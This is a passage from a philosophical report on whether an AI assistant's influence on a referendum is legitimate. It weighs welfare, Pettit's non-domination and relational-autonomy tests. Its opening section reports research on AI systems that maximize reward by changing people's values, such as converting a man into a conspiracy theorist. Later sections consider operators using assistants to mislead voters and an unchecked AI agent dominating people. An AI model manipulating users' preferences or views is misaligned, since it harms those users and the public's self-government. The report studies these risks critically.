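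| Constrained real-time reward | Those people hold at the time, which the AI may not alter | Not allowed | Leave alone |
| Myopic reward | Those people hold now, looking one year ahead | 4 vs. 6 | Leave alone |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has picked as correct | 8 or 18 vs. 12 | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every set, each with a veto | 8 vs. 12 and 18 vs. 12 | Leave alone |

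Real-time reward judges each moment by the values of the people living through it, which sounds reasonable. It favors influence by only one point after two years, but the margin grows by three points every year after that. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a simple class of cases in which the change is irreversible. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will do best by changing the person.

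In one example, an AI can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob hates this at first (−100), but once he has become a conspiracy theorist he loves it (+100 each time). An AI that maximizes real-time reward over more than two steps will convert him. Maximizing final reward permits even more influence of this kind because it ignores Bob's initial objections. This objective resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, since people judge a model's answers only after reading them.

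Judging everything by people's initial values has its own problems. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI meets him, then under this rule the AI should keep him that way, and convert him again if he recovers. Satisfying people's initial values can also turn them against those values. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that went by his initial ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he became.

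Adding 4 to 9 also makes sense only if both sets of values use the same scale, and people whose values have changed may simply score more generously. Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, avoids this problem because it never adds scores across different values. It first requires a policy to be unambiguously desirable, meaning that its expected score is at least as high as inaction's under every θ the person could come to have. Among the policies that qualify, it selects one whose score under any θ can't be raised without lowering the score under another.

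This standard is extremely cautious, because a single possible future self can veto a change that all the others welcome. In many cases, the only policy it allows is inaction. Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could extend to a collective by treating the group's combined preferences as the changing reward function. But combining preferences can hide a minority's objections, and giving a veto to every possible self of every citizen would forbid nearly everything.

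It's also hard to define inaction. If the assistant had declined to discuss the hospital measure, its users might have asked a relative or a rival company's assistant.

More fundamentally, the same change from 4 to 9 could describe a campaign that makes people content with a censored press, or one that persuades a caste society to treat its members as equals. Most of us would condemn the first campaign and welcome the second. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that changing the story can change which verdict seems right, even when the mathematics stays the same. Whether influence is good therefore seems to depend at least partly on how people's values changed, including whether they had accurate information and could argue back. The welfare test counts this only if it affects how well people's lives go. Carroll and colleagues' model has a related gap, since it cannot directly express people's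 preferences about how their preferences change.

### The indirect case for self-government

Someone can defend the welfare test without wanting the most knowledgeable to rule. Arneson, for example, supports democracy because of its results, and thinks people in a democratic society might live better than people governed by experts, even if their laws were worse.

One reason is that voting and taking part in public life may develop people's abilities and make them more willing to cooperate for the common good, as John Stuart Mill speculated in 1861. The political philosopher Jason Brennan suggests that studies of actual democracies have not confirmed this. Arneson replies that we need to know how these societies would have fared under the feasible alternatives.

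Self-government also draws on local knowledge. Village residents know that the last bus from the city hospital leaves at six, which a planner in the capital may not know. Festenstein's *Does Dewey have an epistemic argument for democracy* attributes to John Dewey the further view that hierarchy and class division distort what a society knows about itself, and that democracy can counteract this.

Finally, elections let people correct a government's unforeseen mistakes by voting it out. *An Instrumental Argument for a Human Right to Democracy* (Christiano, 2011) uses empirical studies to argue that democracies normally protect certain urgent human rights, while nondemocracies and partial democracies reliably fail to.

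An AI that knows more than voters would weaken the argument from local knowledge most. An assistant that six million people consult may learn about the bus before any minister does. But people might become less candid once they realized their questions were shaping policy.

The argument from error correction is stronger. An AI that makes fewer mistakes needs less correction. But if everyone consults the same one, they may all get the same wrong answer, and people who no longer form their own views are less likely to notice. Rost discusses Hélène Landemore's argument that diverse groups outperform individual experts, and points out that it may not apply to an AI whose abilities differ in kind from those of any human group.

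The argument that self-government develops people's abilities doesn't require citizens to be good judges, just as children can learn arithmetic by doing sums that a calculator would do better. But on the welfare test, this is one benefit to weigh against others. If an AI's laws would improve each life by 5 units and the loss of political practice would worsen it by 2, people would be better off under the AI's laws. The loss would be smaller if people could develop the same abilities in unions or sports clubs. The indirect case for keeping self-government is therefore strong while AI's advantage is small or uncertain, but it weakens as that advantage grows.

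### The verdict on the referendum

In the example, Yes makes people better off. If this means that total welfare is higher than under No, the assistant's influence passes the test when compared with giving no advice. It might fail when compared with other alternatives, such as a balanced summary, which might have shown voters how to improve the measure, for instance by keeping the rural ambulance stations open.

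It also matters how the advice changed 120,000 minds. If these voters had overestimated the distance to the nearest city hospital and the assistant corrected them, they voted on values they already had, so the problem of changing preferences doesn't arise. If the assistant instead made them care less about their rural neighbors, the verdict may depend on whether we judge by their earlier or later values.

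The result of the welfare test also depends on whether we apply it to a single piece of advice or to the whole arrangement that lets one operator steer elections. Suppose the operator steers ten referendums. Seven of these interventions raise the country's welfare by 2 million units each, and three lower it by 5 million units each. Taken one at a time, seven pass the test. Together, the ten leave the country 1 million units worse off, so the arrangement fails. On polling day, voters may have no way of telling a good intervention from a bad one.

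If the operator had steered well eight times out of ten, the country would have gained 6 million units and the arrangement would have passed the welfare test, at least compared with no steering. Under this test, the operator's ability to rewrite the assistant's instructions overnight is objectionable only to the extent that it makes people worse off, so the four million voters who never consulted the assistant have no complaint about the power itself.

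## The non-domination test: who controls the power to influence?

Under the non-domination test, those four million voters do have a complaint, because the test concerns both who controls the operator's power and how the operator uses it. The test comes from an old idea of freedom. Roman writers used the word *dominatio* for a slave's dependence on a master's will, and thought of a free citizen as someone who had no such master. Pettit and other republican philosophers (the name refers to the Roman republic, not a modern party) generalize this contrast, so that being free means not being subject to domination.

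### Pettit's definition

Gädeke's *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (2020) quotes Pettit's 1997 definition of domination, under which an agent dominates a person to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere "on an arbitrary basis" in certain choices open to that person.

His 2026 paper defines each condition more precisely. Interference includes misrepresenting an option, so the theory covers people who control information as well as masters and tyrants. An agent's power is arbitrary if it is unchecked, however well the agent uses it, so a king who answers to nobody has arbitrary power even if all his decrees are wise.

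The choices that matter most are the basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others, moving house and managing one's own affairs. These differ between societies, but a choice counts as a basic liberty only if everyone can exercise it at the same time. Someone who can take the last seat in a café before you has a little power over your options, but not over a basic liberty.

Nobody can be perfectly safe from everyone else, so Pettit proposes the eyeball test as a standard for how much security is enough. People pass the test when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference because of the other's power to interfere. The test depends on whether they have good reason for fear, not whether they feel it, since a timid person may be afraid of a neighbor who has no power over them, and a brave slave may fear nobody. Legal protection isn't always necessary,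 because the prospect of being shunned may be enough to restrain a rich neighbor.

### Power that nobody uses

In Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit asks us to suppose that he is entirely well disposed towards her. Nora can then do as she likes, but only because Torvald is willing to let her. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) collects some of Pettit's other images for this condition, including a horse that runs where it wants while the rider still holds the reins.

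The slave of a kind master is still not free, so goodwill is not enough to make someone free. Pettit therefore counts only external checks on power, except for internal blocks that disable a person, as a phobia does. A powerful person's conscience doesn't qualify, because people can act against their consciences. By this standard, a company's published promise not to manipulate voters doesn't check its power if the company can withdraw the promise at will.

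An agent can also interfere without dominating. Suppose you give a friend the key to your drinks cabinet and ask them to return it only on 24 hours' notice. If you ask for it tonight and they refuse, they restrict your choice on your own terms. If they keep it for a week because they think you drink too much, they dominate you, however good their motives. Similarly, an assistant that hides political news at a user's request interferes under that user's control, at least while the user can cancel the request.

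### What counts as a check

Republican theorists disagree about whether rules can check power if the people subject to them had no say in writing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes Frank Lovett's example of a dominant group that writes down its privileges and lets independent judges enforce them, while everyone else remains excluded from making the rules. Lovett argued in his earlier work that this reduces domination, because the group can no longer act on a whim. He accepted that even apartheid might in principle stop being dominating if officials followed its rules strictly, although it would still be oppressive. For Pettit, power remains unchecked unless the people subject to it can control it.

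An operator that published its assistant's instructions and obeyed an independent auditor would therefore satisfy Lovett's earlier standard more easily than Pettit's. Voters would know the rules, but the operator would still have written them. This report follows Pettit in defining unchecked power, though Lovett is surely right that predictable rules are better than none.

States are a harder case, because they interfere with everyone through taxes and laws, and no law pleases every citizen. Pettit's solution is for citizens to share control of the state equally. A constitution can guarantee the right to leave. The rule of law and independent courts can stop officials from singling people out. Elections limit which laws the government can choose, and so do challenges in the courts, in the media and on the streets.

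People can have equal control even when some of them don't get their way. Suppose the government builds a prison near your house. Under Pettit's tough-luck test, the system should give you good reason to think that this was just tough luck, rather than the product of a hostile or indifferent will. The system can pass even if some official disliked you, as long as its proper operation would have put the prison there anyway.

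Simpson notices that Pettit's earlier account of popular control, surprisingly, does not seem to require elections. Its conditions would apparently be met if software could infer everyone's political preferences from their searches and posts as accurately as an election does, a fair procedure turned these preferences into policy, and the public stood ready to resist a government that ignored them. However, whoever ran the software would also need external checks, or they would dominate the public.

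### An operator that never interferes

In a second version of the referendum, the operator does not interfere. The assistant gives a balanced summary that moves no votes overall, and the No side wins. The operator's staff know that one overnight change to the assistant's instructions would have reversed the result. They have known this through ten referendums and have never made the change. No outsider can inspect the instructions, no law restricts them, and users have no comparable assistant to switch to.

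The arrangement passes the welfare test if people are as well off as they would be without the operator's power. But it fails the non-domination test, because the operator can misrepresent the measure to six million people and so affect how they vote, and nothing outside the company stops it. It also fails the eyeball test, because a legislator drafting a tax on the company would have reason to soften the bill.

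An operator that could only supply accurate and fairly presented arguments would not dominate its users by Pettit's definition, no matter how many votes it changed. But an operator that can rewrite the assistant's instructions to improve its advice can usually also rewrite them to mislead users. A regulator with the power to block misleading instructions could end this domination, even if the assistant remained highly influential.

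The four million people who never consulted the assistant have a different complaint, since the operator cannot use it to misrepresent anything to them. Their complaint is about the law that the referendum produces, which the state will enforce against them. On Pettit's view, this enforcement is acceptable only if citizens share control of the state equally, and one company now has a far larger share than anyone else. The Yes voters may have lost only through bad luck, but the system gives them no assurance of that, because the operator could have caused the same defeat on purpose.

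Competition might check the operator's power. An operator that can move one user in fifty needs about 2.5 million users to change the 50,001 votes that would reverse this result. If rivals took four million of its six million users, it could change only 40,000 votes and No would still win. But each remaining user would still be exposed to misrepresentation, and in a closer referendum the operator could again decide the outcome.

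### Does only the probability of interference matter?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, whose critique Simpson summarizes, argue that the probability of interference over time can explain everything valuable about republican freedom. Nobody wants to live beside a violent neighbor, even one in a good mood, because the mood may change. They think a power to interfere takes away no freedom if interference really won't happen.

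Imagine two countries in which each referendum has a 1% chance of being rigged through an AI assistant. In one, the operator can steer the vote at will and does so once in a hundred referendums. In the other, strict controls keep the operator from steering any vote, but hackers have a 1% chance of breaking in and rigging each referendum. Carter and Kramer would consider voters in the two countries equally free, while Pettit would say that voters in the country with the powerful operator have an additional complaint.

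Pettit explains this by distinguishing what an existing agent can do from the possibility that such an agent will appear. Both countries have reason to worry about the 1%, but in one of them an agent already has the power, and voters depend on its permission no matter how rarely it refuses.

Permission matters partly because people adapt to it. A newspaper that wants fair referendums has reason to flatter the operator, while a newspaper in the other country has nobody to flatter. A defender of the probability view can account for some of this. If criticizing the operator would raise the chance of interference from 1% to 30%, the newspaper can no longer criticize it safely, which is a loss of freedom on any theory. The two views then differ only when the agent's restraint doesn't depend on how people behave.

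Kramer imagines a gentle giant who is strong enough to overpower everyone nearby but prefers to live alone, foraging and meditating. Kramer thinks the giant dominates his neighbors but doesn't reduce their freedom. It is hard to say what they have lost, and Pettit's claim that they are unfree seems strained. Simpson worries that the debate may become a standoff over words, since "she will not interfere, but she could" and "she could interfere, but she will not" describe the same facts.

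But the objection is weaker here because the test is for legitimacy. Kramer accepts that the giant dominates, and a small chance of misuse doesn't give anyone the right to hold power. If a stranger occupied the president's office and signed exactly the bills the elected president would have signed, citizens could still question the stranger's right to be there.

A related worry is that Pettit's definition covers too much. The encyclopedia entry cites Marilyn Friedman's examples of a naturally persuasive person who could talk gullible people out of their savings and a devoted carer who could injure a patient. Neither seems to dominate anyone merely by having that ability. Friedman suggests counting only actual or attempted interference, but Victoria Costa objects that a wife who avoids her husband's anger by constantly placating him would then not count as dominated. A better fix is to ask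 what an agent could do without risking punishment. Fraud law constrains the persuasive person and abuse law constrains the carer, but nothing comparable constrains the operator in the example.

### Could the public dominate everyone?

Simpson argues that nobody can be free in Pettit's sense, because enough people acting together could always overpower anyone. He imagines a slave with three masters, none of whom can overpower him alone, though any two can. One master wants to attack, and the other two refuse. The slave is still dominated, since he is safe only as long as both of them keep refusing.

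Now suppose that all three masters are benevolent. The slave would come to harm only if two of them changed their minds, but he still has reason to keep all three happy, and only their own goodwill restrains them. Simpson concludes that they jointly dominate him. He compares the slave to a Dalit, a member of India's most oppressed castes, who draws water from a well in a village where everyone has sincerely given up caste prejudice. The villagers' convictions protect the Dalit, but Pettit doesn't count convictions as a check.

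Ordinary citizens are in the same position with respect to their neighbors. The state can protect them, but then something has to check the state. In Pettit's theory, that check is ultimately the people's readiness to resist, if necessary by revolution. Simpson argues that if unorganized people have the power to overthrow a government by acting together, they also have the power to crush any individual, and if they lack that power, the state dominates them.

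Pettit replies that a power nobody is aware of having isn't yet a power to interfere. Suppose you walk into a café full of hostile racists. If each customer knows that the others would join in driving you out, they dominate you as a group. But if each would join in and none knows that the others would too, there is only a danger that they will come to dominate you.

Pettit also distinguishes collectives that make plans from those that only carry out plans they already have. A local council can decide what to do about almost any new danger, while a team of lifeguards may have procedures only for cramp, currents and rocks. Pettit thinks the people resemble the lifeguards. A constitution gives them ready-made ways of voting out governments and challenging officials, but no procedure for persecuting a particular citizen. Likewise, drivers can avoid collisions together by all following the rules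 of the road, but this doesn't enable them to organize attacks on cyclists.

This is a good answer to the suggestion that every imaginable crowd dominates us, but it is less convincing about revolution, for which constitutions rarely provide a procedure. Pettit accepts that a people might act outside its constitution, as Americans did in 1787, but says this is a power they could acquire rather than one they already have. If so, it is unclear what checks a government that cancels the next election.

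AI could make the missing coordination much easier. If an assistant told six million users to boycott a shopkeeper, and told each that the others had received the same message, it would supply both the plan and the shared awareness that Pettit assumes a crowd lacks. The users would then resemble the customers in the café, and whoever controlled the message would have great power over the shopkeeper.

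Simpson concludes that freedom must partly depend on other people's civic virtue. That doesn't justify removing checks on the operator where they are possible and trusting the company's conscience instead. People who live together have to trust one another to some extent because they cannot avoid being exposed to one another, whereas a society can usually avoid giving one company unchecked power over its votes.

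### Subordination instead of domination

In a 2026 paper, Pettit sets out and responds to Niko Kolodny's view that republicans have misidentified what is wrong with slavery and caste. Kolodny thinks the basic complaint is subordination, meaning that one person stands below another in a social hierarchy. This can happen because the other person has power over them, has more power than they do over third parties, or is held in higher regard for no good reason.

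Kolodny thinks people can be subordinate only to other people, not to a state or a company, because he considers it a category mistake to rank a human being below a collective. But people can be subordinate to the officials of these bodies, because the state "is, when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". Officials avoid being superiors if, among other things, they act for impersonal reasons and answer to the public, and citizens have equal opportunities to influence them.

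Pettit grants that both ideals may have their attractions, but denies that Kolodny's better explains what a slave can complain about. In his view, the more obvious complaint is that the master can hurt the slave, and the slave's low rank comes mostly from that power. Pettit also points out that subordination, as Kolodny defines it, depends on attitudes. It arises when the stronger party uses or welcomes the power, or when the weaker party submits. If Torvald regrets his power and never uses it, Nora's subordination could end while the law still allows him to control her life. Weaker parties might even seem obliged to be defiant, and to blame if they are not.

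Kolodny also thinks Pettit's theory makes domination inescapable, because any set of people might form a collective will against someone. Pettit replies, as he did to Simpson, that a group that might form is different from one that exists and knows what it can do. He accepts that existing collectives can dominate people, and considers this an advantage of his theory.

Automated workplaces illustrate this disagreement. The encyclopedia entry describes Yanis Varoufakis's account of warehouses where algorithms set workloads, cut the paid hours of slow workers and sometimes fire them, typically without any way to contest the decision. On Kolodny's view, no worker is subordinate to the software, so the complaint must concern the people who own or manage the warehouse. Often it should. But Pettit better explains why a worker who has lost a job and cannot appeal has a serious complaint even if no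 manager looks down on them. Kolodny allows that being subject to "alien power" may also be objectionable, though he thinks inferiority matters more.

Kolodny's view has a different difficulty with the referendum. As a rule for voting procedures, equal influence requires only that each vote have the same chance of being decisive, assuming artificially that every pattern of other votes is equally likely. All ten million votes meet this condition no matter how the operator instructs the assistant. The operator's influence is unequal only in the informal sense, and Kolodny thinks that equalizing informal influence might require unacceptable limits on free expression.

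### Who dominates when AI is the means?

In *Freedom in the Digital Age*, Maas (2025) argues that citizens' basic liberties now depend on AI systems that they do not control. Hospitals, courts, banks and benefits offices increasingly use software to make or help make decisions. These decisions affect what else people can do, since someone who doesn't get the treatment they need may be unable to work. In one case Maas describes, a system that predicted patients' health needs consistently underestimated those of black patients, who missed out on care as a result. People can hardly leave the health service to avoid such a system, as they could leave a social media platform.

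Maas claims that the people affected by bad decisions also have no effective control. Bad decisions alone would not amount to domination. Better explanations would not give people control, because a dictator can explain exactly how he will treat his subjects and still do as he pleases. Voluntary public consultation would not give them control either, because developers would still decide whom to invite and whether to listen.

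Maas is less clear about who dominates. The abstract of *Making Sense of Digital Domination* (Maas, 2024), a shorter version of the argument, describes domination as a relation between the AI and the person subjected to it. In the dissertation, Maas calls this shorthand for a system that includes the people who build and use the AI. But in a footnote there, Maas treats an algorithmic system as an agent because it changes state depending on whom it interacts with.

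Pettit's account of agency is stricter. An agent must represent its circumstances and use those representations to reliably bring about some goal as the circumstances vary. A formula that flags every benefit claim with a score above 70 gives different outputs for different applicants, but that doesn't make it an agent, because it doesn't represent what it could do to anyone. If nobody can check the benefits office, the office dominates claimants by means of the formula. Republican theorists usually reply to talk of domination by systems in the same way, by arguing that agents dominate people through systems.

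If an AI agent ran the office and could decide which evidence to request, investigate unusual claims and change its approach when applicants responded, it would resemble Pettit's plan-making council more than a scoring formula. Pettit adds that a dominator must be aware of its power to interfere. His definition of agency does not mention consciousness, so perhaps it would be enough for the AI to represent what it could do to applicants and use this in its plans. If nobody could stop or correct it, the AI itself could then dominate people. Robert Sparrow reaches a similar conclusion even about a friendly superintelligence.

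But if officials can reverse the AI's decisions whenever they like, they hold the final power, and the question is who checks them. Training the AI never to mistreat claimants doesn't remove the problem either. For Pettit, an internal restraint counts only if it disables the agent. Training might conceivably do this, but the developer who can retrain the AI still has the power to remove the restraint.

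The company is the clearest candidate for a dominator, because it can make plans and usually knows what its products can do. But the awareness condition has the awkward consequence that a company can partly avoid dominating voters by never measuring how persuasive its assistant is. The operator in the referendum knows that it can instruct the assistant to mislead users, which is enough for power over their individual choices, but it may not know that it can decide the result. Pettit would call this a likely possibility of domination, which would become actual as soon as someone at the company worked out that the assistant could change enough votes.

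Often several organizations share the power to influence. Suppose a developer sets the weights in a hospital's triage system and the hospital chooses the cutoff for treatment, so that neither could exclude a particular patient without the other. They are like Simpson's masters, except that a contract lets each rely on the other's cooperation. On Pettit's view, this could make them a dominating team, in which case splitting the decision would not protect the patient.

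Another question is whom the company dominates. Pettit is willing to assume that the domination of a group matters only because of its effect on individual members, while Iris Marion Young connects domination more directly to the standing of social groups. For Pettit, if a foreign company could steer a people's referendum, the people has a complaint because each citizen loses their equal share in controlling the state. This avoids the difficulty Valentini found in saying whom Sweden would wrong by taking over Canada, because it doesn't give the people an interest of its own.

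Maas goes further and holds that everyone in a digital society is subject to domination, even when no harmful system is making decisions about them. The dominators are "potential successful innovators", because companies can release new technology before any law controls it. By Pettit's standards this is too strong. A company that doesn't exist yet may come to dominate people, but it has no power over anyone now.

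But Maas relies here on Gädeke's view that domination lies in social structures. Gädeke argues that a mugger with a gun doesn't necessarily dominate the victim. The mugger has only exploited an opportunity if the police would take the victim seriously. But if society leaves people like the victim without recourse, they lack protection even when nobody robs them. Citizens without legal protection against new AI systems are in a similar position, and one can accept this without calling future companies their masters. Pettit himself says that people may complain to the state for failing to protect them, even where no one else is to blame.

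Maas's remedy is "participation teeth", meaning legal powers that force developers to take the public's input into account. The European Union's AI Act says that deployers of high-risk systems "could involve relevant stakeholders" when assessing the systems' impact, which leaves the decision to the deployers. Maas would require an independent party in the design process, and would make developers disclose how they used the public's input and let participants contest it. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). Timing would also matter for the referendum, because a six-month appeal would not check an operator that could change the result overnight.

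## The relational autonomy test: can a people still form and revise its own aims?

Suppose the country in the referendum example finds a fast enough check. An elected regulator reads every change to the assistant's instructions before it takes effect and blocks any that would mislead voters. The assistant now passes the non-domination test. Twenty years later, citizens still vote, but they have mostly stopped discussing ballot measures with one another because asking the assistant is quicker and its answers are good. The local newspapers have closed, and few people remember how to run a campaign.

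Nobody dominates these citizens, yet they seem less able to govern themselves than before. The relational autonomy test is an attempt to explain why. Under this test, influence is illegitimate if it damages a people's ability to form, revise and negotiate its aims. The idea comes from feminist philosophers, who first applied it to individuals.

### Autonomy for individuals

A person is autonomous when they act on motives and values that are their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* recounts that early feminist writers distrusted this ideal because it seemed to describe a "self-made man" who needs nobody. Later writers kept the ideal without requiring self-sufficiency. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, who edited the collection *Relational Autonomy* in 2000, used that term for theories on which relationships and social position shape who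 people are. Parents, teachers and friends help a person become autonomous, and an oppressive upbringing can prevent it. Republicans don't demand self-sufficiency either, which is why Pettit prefers the old word "independency" to "independence".

Relational theorists disagree about what autonomy requires. A standard test case is Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, who wears what her husband likes, invites his friends and moves to a new city for his job. She hardly forms any interests of her own, and she is content.

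Procedural theories judge a person's autonomy by how they came to want their way of life. In John Christman's version, a desire is a person's own if they can reflect competently and would not feel alienated from the desire after reflecting on how they acquired it. The theory does not restrict what people may want, so a nun or a devoted wife can be as autonomous as anyone else. Considering a desire's history also helps with desires implanted by hypnosis, which are a problem for theories that consider only a person's present state of mind.

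Paul Benson objects that this test misses some deep influences. He describes a successful eighteen-year-old student who spends a lot of time and money on her looks because she has absorbed the idea that her worth depends on them. She would not have resisted that idea even if she had paid attention to how she acquired it. Christman's test therefore seems to count her desire to look good as her own, which many feminists find hard to accept.

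Substantive theories add restrictions. Some restrict the content of choices, so that nobody can autonomously choose to be subservient. Marina Oshana's restriction is instead about the conditions in which a person lives. Autonomous people must have actual power over the important matters in their lives. On this view, the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient", while a newly released prisoner who can reason well is autonomous even if he would rather go back to prison. Some philosophers classify Oshana's theory as a separate kind, but it raises similar problems.

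Mackenzie has since suggested that these theories describe three dimensions of autonomy: having real opportunities to decide, having the skills to do so, and seeing oneself as entitled to decide. A people could lose any of them. Its government could abolish referendums, its citizens could forget how to argue, or they could come to believe that political decisions are not theirs to make. The country with the elected regulator still has opportunities to decide but is losing the skills to do so.

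### Young's account of peoples

Most work on AI and autonomy concerns individuals. *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* (Laitinen and Sahlgren, 2021), for instance, includes relations with others in its account of autonomy but expressly sets collective autonomy aside. The political theorist Iris Marion Young had already extended relational autonomy to peoples, though she was not writing about AI.

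In *Self-determination as non-domination*, Young (2005) rejects the common view that a people determines itself when outsiders leave it alone. Neighboring peoples affect each other constantly, and a stronger one can dominate a weaker one by setting the conditions under which the weaker one must act. In Young's example, the US government rarely interferes in Mexico's internal politics, but what Americans do at home constrains Mexico's government and businesses. A rule of non-interference also protects governments that dominate their own minorities.

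Young takes indigenous peoples as the model instead of the nation-state. Few of them want a state of their own, and most live scattered among other groups. They want control over land and resources, and often want the surrounding state to help pay for their schools and clinics. Young thinks a people can consistently demand both autonomy and a subsidy, though critics see a contradiction, because a group without resources has little means of governing itself.

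On Young's account, a self-determining people can set its own ends and act on them, as long as it respects others and cooperates with them. This has four requirements. Outsiders should normally stay out of the group's affairs. Those harmed by the group's actions have a right to negotiate with it about those actions. Groups that share problems need joint institutions in which they have equal status. Weak or poor groups should receive enough support to pursue their way of life and negotiate competently. Young thinks a Palestinian state beside Israel, for example, would still need some assurance of fair access to the region's scarce water, which sovereignty alone would not provide.

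An AI assistant can also set the conditions under which others act. If six in ten voters learn about a ballot measure from the same assistant, both campaigns have to write material that it will pick up and summarize well. The operator hasn't interfered with either campaign, but both must adapt to a system that neither helped design.

Depending on the assistant is not a problem in itself. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026), a study of technology for disabled people, argues that similar forms of dependence can feel empowering or oppressive, according to whether users have authority over the terms. A blind person who decides when a device describes the room and what it leaves out depends on it as much as one who has to accept the manufacturer's settings.

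### Four questions about AI influence

Young's account suggests four questions to ask about any AI that influences a people:

- Are the group's channels for deliberation intact, so that members can hear one another's arguments and answer them?
- Can the group reverse course, both in law and in practice?
- Can its minorities speak, and do others hear them?
- Does the group help set the terms on which the AI influences it?

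In the referendum, the assistant's advice leads voters to pass the measure to close small rural hospitals. The No campaign can read and answer a leaflet from the Yes campaign, but it can't reply to millions of private conversations. Suppose the assistant told city voters that patients die more often in small hospitals. Rural doctors might have pointed out that those patients are older, but they never learned that anyone was making the argument. This damages deliberation even if the statistic is correct. The operator could repair much of the damage by publishing the arguments the assistant gives.

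Voters can repeal the law later, although by then the rural doctors may have moved away. Stilz doesn't think self-determination requires elections, but does think a people must have some way to withdraw its authorization from a regime, such as a procedure for amending the constitution. A steered vote on hospitals leaves that ability mostly intact, but steering a vote on whether to regulate the assistant would be much worse, because it could remove the people's means of correcting the steering.

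Rural patients, the minority here, can vote, but a vote doesn't let them explain their concerns. If the assistant builds its summary from published material, and rural patients have published very little, the summary may leave out the long ambulance journeys that worry them most. But the assistant could also help a patient who has never written to a newspaper draft a good letter. Whether it makes rural patients' concerns more or less likely to be heard depends on how it works and who uses it.

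The answer to the last question is clearly no. The operator alone writes the instructions, even if it uses them only to give balanced summaries.

As described, the influence fails the test on its terms and may also fail on deliberation. It is less clear how serious a failure must be before a people lacks autonomy. Marilyn Friedman, who defends a procedural theory, thinks autonomy comes in degrees and that a choice needs only to reach a threshold to count as autonomous. The same must be true of peoples, since no country has ever had perfect public debate, but nobody has worked out where the threshold lies. The judgment also depends on what public debate was like before the assistant. If voters previously got their news from two papers with the same owner, the assistant may have improved the debate.

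Christman's theory suggests a partial check. After the vote, the operator could show the 120,000 switchers exactly how the assistant had advised them and why. If more than 70,000 of them disowned their votes, the Yes majority would disappear. But people who had relied on the assistant since childhood might approve of anything it had done, as Benson's student approves of the standards she grew up with.

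### Levy's objection

Levy (2008), in *Self-determination, Non-domination, and Federalism*, objects that Young's theory concerns the merits of decisions, when the problem is who has jurisdiction over them. A group can use the theory to judge whether a decision would dominate its neighbors, but not to determine who was entitled to make that decision.

*Institutional Political Responsibility in a Complex Environment* (Neer, 2009) describes Levy's objection that Young treats non-interference as all or nothing. Levy distinguishes the scope of authority (the range of issues it covers) from its degree (how independently the group can decide them), so a small people can have nearly complete independence over a few matters. Others can still negotiate by trying to persuade the people that holds the right to decide. If the parties must instead negotiate over who holds that right, the stronger side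 has the advantage, and Levy says such an arrangement "unavoidably tends to multiply initial power imbalances".

This is a serious problem for the question about terms. Suppose a country's electoral commission has twelve staff and the operator has two hundred lawyers. If they must first negotiate whether the commission may regulate the AI's answers about ballot measures, the operator can prolong the talks until after the vote. A law that gives the commission the final say on this narrow matter would protect the country much better, and the operator could still argue its case.

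Levy concedes that Young's optimism about democratic encounters may favor looser arrangements, in which groups often revisit which institution should do what. Such arrangements have some appeal for a technology whose effects are hard to foresee. But someone has to decide in the meantime, and a people should decide questions about its own votes.

Herr (2008), in *Politics of Difference and Nationalism*, similarly argues that weaker nations need a right of non-interference before they can take part in joint institutions as equals. The argument starts from the weakness of existing institutions. Rich states dominate the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization, and a few powers hold vetoes at the UN Security Council.

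Herr and Young disagree about the Skull Valley Goshutes, a Native American tribe in Utah that offered in the late 1990s to store nuclear waste on its land for as much as $100 million. Young thought the risk to neighbors justified outside intervention in a self-determined decision. Herr doubts that the decision was self-determined, because the tribe was desperately poor, industry and the federal government had already contaminated the area, and a few leaders had acted without consulting most members. A poor country that accepts a foreign company's free AI system, on whatever terms the company offers, may be in a similar position. The country's agreement would not show that its people had helped set the terms.

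### Does being affected give anyone a say?

Young's right to negotiate starts from harm to others, and it is close to the broader all-affected principle. In Stilz's formulation, this principle says that everyone affected by a decision should have a right to participate in the procedure that governs it. Stilz rejects it, using an example from Robert Nozick. If four men propose to the same woman, her answer will affect all of them, but none of them should get a vote. Similarly, Harvard did not owe the 35,315 applicants it rejected in 2016 a say in its admissions policy. And the choice of which language to use in the Navajo Nation's schools belongs to the Navajo, even though it affects textbook salesmen and English teachers elsewhere.

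Stilz accepts that decision-makers must take other people's interests into account, but this doesn't always require giving them a vote. Suppose factories in Peru pollute the air in Bolivia. In a joint referendum, 30 million Peruvians could outvote 10 million Bolivians and keep the factories running. An international commission that heard both sides and allowed appeals might protect the Bolivians better.

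The operator could use this argument against the relational autonomy test. It might say that the assistant is its own product, and that voters affected by its instructions have no more right to a say in them than applicants have in Harvard's decisions. This is a good reply to a user who wants a say in the assistant's tone of voice. It fails for ballot measures, because there the operator affects how a people makes its own decision. Similarly, the woman owes her suitors no vote on whom she marries, but she can object if one of them edits the letters she receives from the others.

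A people therefore has a claim to help set the terms because it has authority over its own decisions. Being affected is not enough, so a foreign firm that sells equipment to rural hospitals has no claim to shape the assistant's advice, however much money it could lose. This restriction makes the test more plausible, but it also concedes much of Levy's point, since we need to know which decisions belong to whom before we can apply the test.

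The kind of say a people gets also matters. If a billion users worldwide elected the operator's board, this country's ten million citizens would have at most 1% of the votes. Stilz argues that a tiny share in a vast electorate gives nobody meaningful control. A national commission with authority over ballot advice would do more for self-determination than a global vote, even though the vote sounds more democratic.

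### Overruling a people for the sake of its autonomy

Khader (2020) argues in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* that theories like Oshana's can hurt the people they are meant to help. A person's autonomy is usually a reason not to overrule their choices. If good social conditions are part of autonomy, oppressed people are by definition less autonomous than their oppressors and have less protection against others who want to decide for them.

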